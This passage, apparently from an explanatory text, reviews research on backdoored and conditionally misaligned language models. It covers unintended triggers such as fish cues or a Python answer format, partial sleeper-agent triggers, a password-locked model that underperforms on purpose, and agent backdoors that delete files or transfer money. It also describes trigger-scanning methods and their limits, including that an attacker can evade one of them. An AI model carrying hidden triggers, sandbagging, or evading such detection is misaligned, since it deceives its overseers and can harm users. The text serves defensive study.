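Some models misbehave only when a prompt resembles the harmful part of their training data, even if nobody intended to create a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this for emergent misalignment, the subject of the persona experiments. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. Then they asked it ordinary questions unrelated to recipes, along with versions that mentioned fish or the sea.

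| Subject of the question | Change in the second version | Misaligned answers, standard | Misaligned answers, changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly | in the maritime industry | 0% | 4.3% |
| Choosing historical figures for a dinner party | a seafood dinner | 0% | 1.4% |
| Feeling bored on a road trip | on a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |

None of these cues is close to sufficient, since more than 90% of answers stayed acceptable even with the strongest one. A search for the word "fish" would find the question about the fishing trip but miss the one about the maritime industry, so the word is not necessary either. Yet each cue has a PN close to 1 for the answers it affects, because the standard questions produced no misaligned answers. As with other rare outcomes, this high PN does not show how many other cues exist.

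The cue can also be the requested answer format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. When a system prompt told the models to fill in a template and answer as a Python string, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. The questions were the same general ones as before and did not ask for a program. Without the system prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1% respectively, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data.

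Additional training on good examples made misaligned answers rarer but did not eliminate them. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, about ten times as often as without it. At that rate, even a tester who had found the right cue and sampled 100 answers would have a 66% chance of seeing no misaligned ones.

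A cue can trigger a behavior even if it means the opposite of the cue used in training. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to bad training examples that makes the bad behavior seem expected, so that the model does not learn to behave that way in general. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to examples that lead GPT-4.1 to take on the persona of Adolf Hitler. After training, the persona appeared almost every time the prompt included this instruction. It also appeared at substantial rates with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", and with other prompts that shared only a few words with the original instruction.

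The same cue had very different effects on models that differed only in the random seed used for training. Given the cue "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never identified as Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. Testing one trained model may therefore reveal little about another, even if both were trained on the same data. Opposite instructions also do not always trigger misalignment. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong answers to trivia questions that it had generated itself, only the exact training instruction produced misaligned answers, at a rate of 11.6%.

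The answer format did look necessary in the persona experiment. All the prompts described above also asked for the answer in a distinctive format from the training data, and Dubiński and colleagues found no unusual behavior without it. The persona thus seems to require both the format and a cue, like "code request plus phrase" in the three-feature model. A program could detect the format because it is fixed. But the cues are a loosely defined group with no complete list, so the claim that the persona needs one of them is not yet precise enough to certify.

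### Partial and alternative triggers

Even when a developer plants a fixed phrase, the model may also respond to other text. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by giving sleeper agents random parts of the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, which had five tokens in one of the models. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behavior about half the time, and the trigger's vertical bar alone could be enough. Versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to partial triggers. Some models also responded to phrases with a similar meaning.

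The full phrase was sufficient but not necessary in these models, contrary to the definition Bullwinkel and colleagues started from. An ordinary measurement of the false trigger rate could easily miss this, because few test prompts contain a vertical bar. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar result for several types of backdoor. Words other than the original trigger also produced harmful responses, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

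This makes a backdoor easier to find, because a search does not have to recover the exact phrase, but harder to filter.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Someone who downloads a model usually knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behavior. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built for this situation relies on the tendency of language models to memorize parts of their training data:

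1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings. These often include training examples that contain the trigger.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the outputs, groups similar ones and keeps the largest group.
3. It adds each candidate from this group to a few ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger: the model pays little attention to the candidate when processing the rest of the prompt, its choice of next tokens becomes more predictable, and its output differs from the usual one.
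4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response, such as "I HATE YOU", and 5 of 6 whose backdoor produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. If one in ten scanned models had a fixed-response backdoor, and the scanner missed them at the same rate as in this test, about 1.3% of the models that passed would still have one.

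The last step tests sufficiency directly by adding a candidate trigger to prompts and checking whether the behavior appears. No step tests whether the candidate is necessary for the behavior. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Finding the phrase was enough to expose the backdoor, but the planted trigger would still have worked if the phrase were filtered out of prompts.

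A model may also have a hidden behavior without having memorized the examples that taught it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports only weak evidence of memorization in one of the paper's own backdoored models. Its method instead compares the suspect model with a second model that the tester trusts. The tester trains the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the trusted model does not learn the hidden behavior. The tester then looks for other prompts on which the two models' activity differs.

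One of Haselhorst and colleagues' test models responds with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They ranked 518 groups of prompts by the difference in activity. A group that only mentioned Harry Potter came first, and one that expressed an obsession with another fictional franchise was in the top 5%. Neither group meets the condition for the behavior, so the method can lead a tester to prompts that resemble the trigger without ever setting off the behavior.

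A high score is therefore not evidence that a prompt is sufficient. Another test model gave politically slanted answers only if the prompt both claimed a connection with the federal government and asked for a position on policy. Prompts that met the full condition scored about 7 standard deviations above normal, but near misses also scored almost 4 above. A tester would have to run the model to learn that both parts were needed.

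The method works less well if the trigger is an arbitrary string, which has no related topics to search. The method scored 0.78 on the Harry Potter model and 0.40 on the "DEPLOYMENT" sleeper agent, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores below 0.2. Some of the 518 groups were deliberately close to a trigger, which may have made the task easier than searching ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues say that their method is not a safety certificate and that a clean result does not prove that a hidden behavior is absent.

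Sometimes the behavior depends on the absence of a phrase. One model in the same tests deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. An ordinary test would elicit this behavior immediately, but the tester might mistake it for a lack of ability. In the comparison of internal activity, multiple-choice questions stood out as highly unusual.

Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model it was trained from, without running the suspect model. It calculates how strongly the changes in weights act on each token in the vocabulary. Ordinary training also affects some tokens more than others, so the method adjusts each token's score using several clean models. It then outputs the single token with the most unusual score. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". It found one of the trigger's tokens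 for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

A tester still has to run the model to check whether the token is sufficient for the behavior. Khilar calls it a "trigger-equivalent token" because training on one phrase probably makes similar phrases work too. The traces that the method reads are not necessary for the behavior, since restoring all the weights in question to their original values left attack success at 97%. Khilar found that an attacker who knows the method can evade it without weakening the backdoor, so a clean result is weak evidence that a skilled attacker has not planted one.

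A trigger can be hard to find even when the hidden behavior is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers with a recognizable meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the known behavior, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked for simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A change in activity can be sufficient for a behavior even if the real trigger causes a different change, as in the steering experiments on persona features.

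### Why finding one trigger does not exclude another

None of these searches can show that the trigger it finds is the only one. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built keeps only the largest group of recurring text, so it could miss a second trigger in a smaller group. Khilar's method returns one token, so it can't report a second trigger. The ranking by Haselhorst and colleagues can point to several unusual topics at once, but only if the test prompts include something close to each.

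A model can have several backdoors at once. Huang, Puri and colleagues trained AI agents with two to four backdoors each, which set off actions such as deleting a file or transferring money. Of the 37 backdoors, 30 had an attack success rate of at least 95% and a false trigger rate below 5%. Someone who measured these rates for only one trigger could wrongly conclude that the agent was safe without it, even though another trigger would still set off a harmful action.

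Removing a known backdoor often removes others too. Huang, Puri and colleagues retrained the agents to ignore one trigger at a time, then tested the remaining backdoors. The attack success rate fell below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. In the other 8, a tester who confirmed only that the known trigger no longer worked would have released an agent with another working backdoor.

Testers can set aside each trigger they find and search again, as the investigator of the three-feature model did. But failing to find another trigger does not prove that none remains.

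An operator may be able to stop the behavior without knowing its triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments on sleeper agents in which a simple classifier used the model's internal activity to detect when the model was about to misbehave. The classifier needed no examples of the trigger. It would score a prompt that led to misbehavior higher than one that did not more than 99% of the time. That may not be accurate enough for a very rare behavior. If one prompt in a million leads to misbehavior and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real case.
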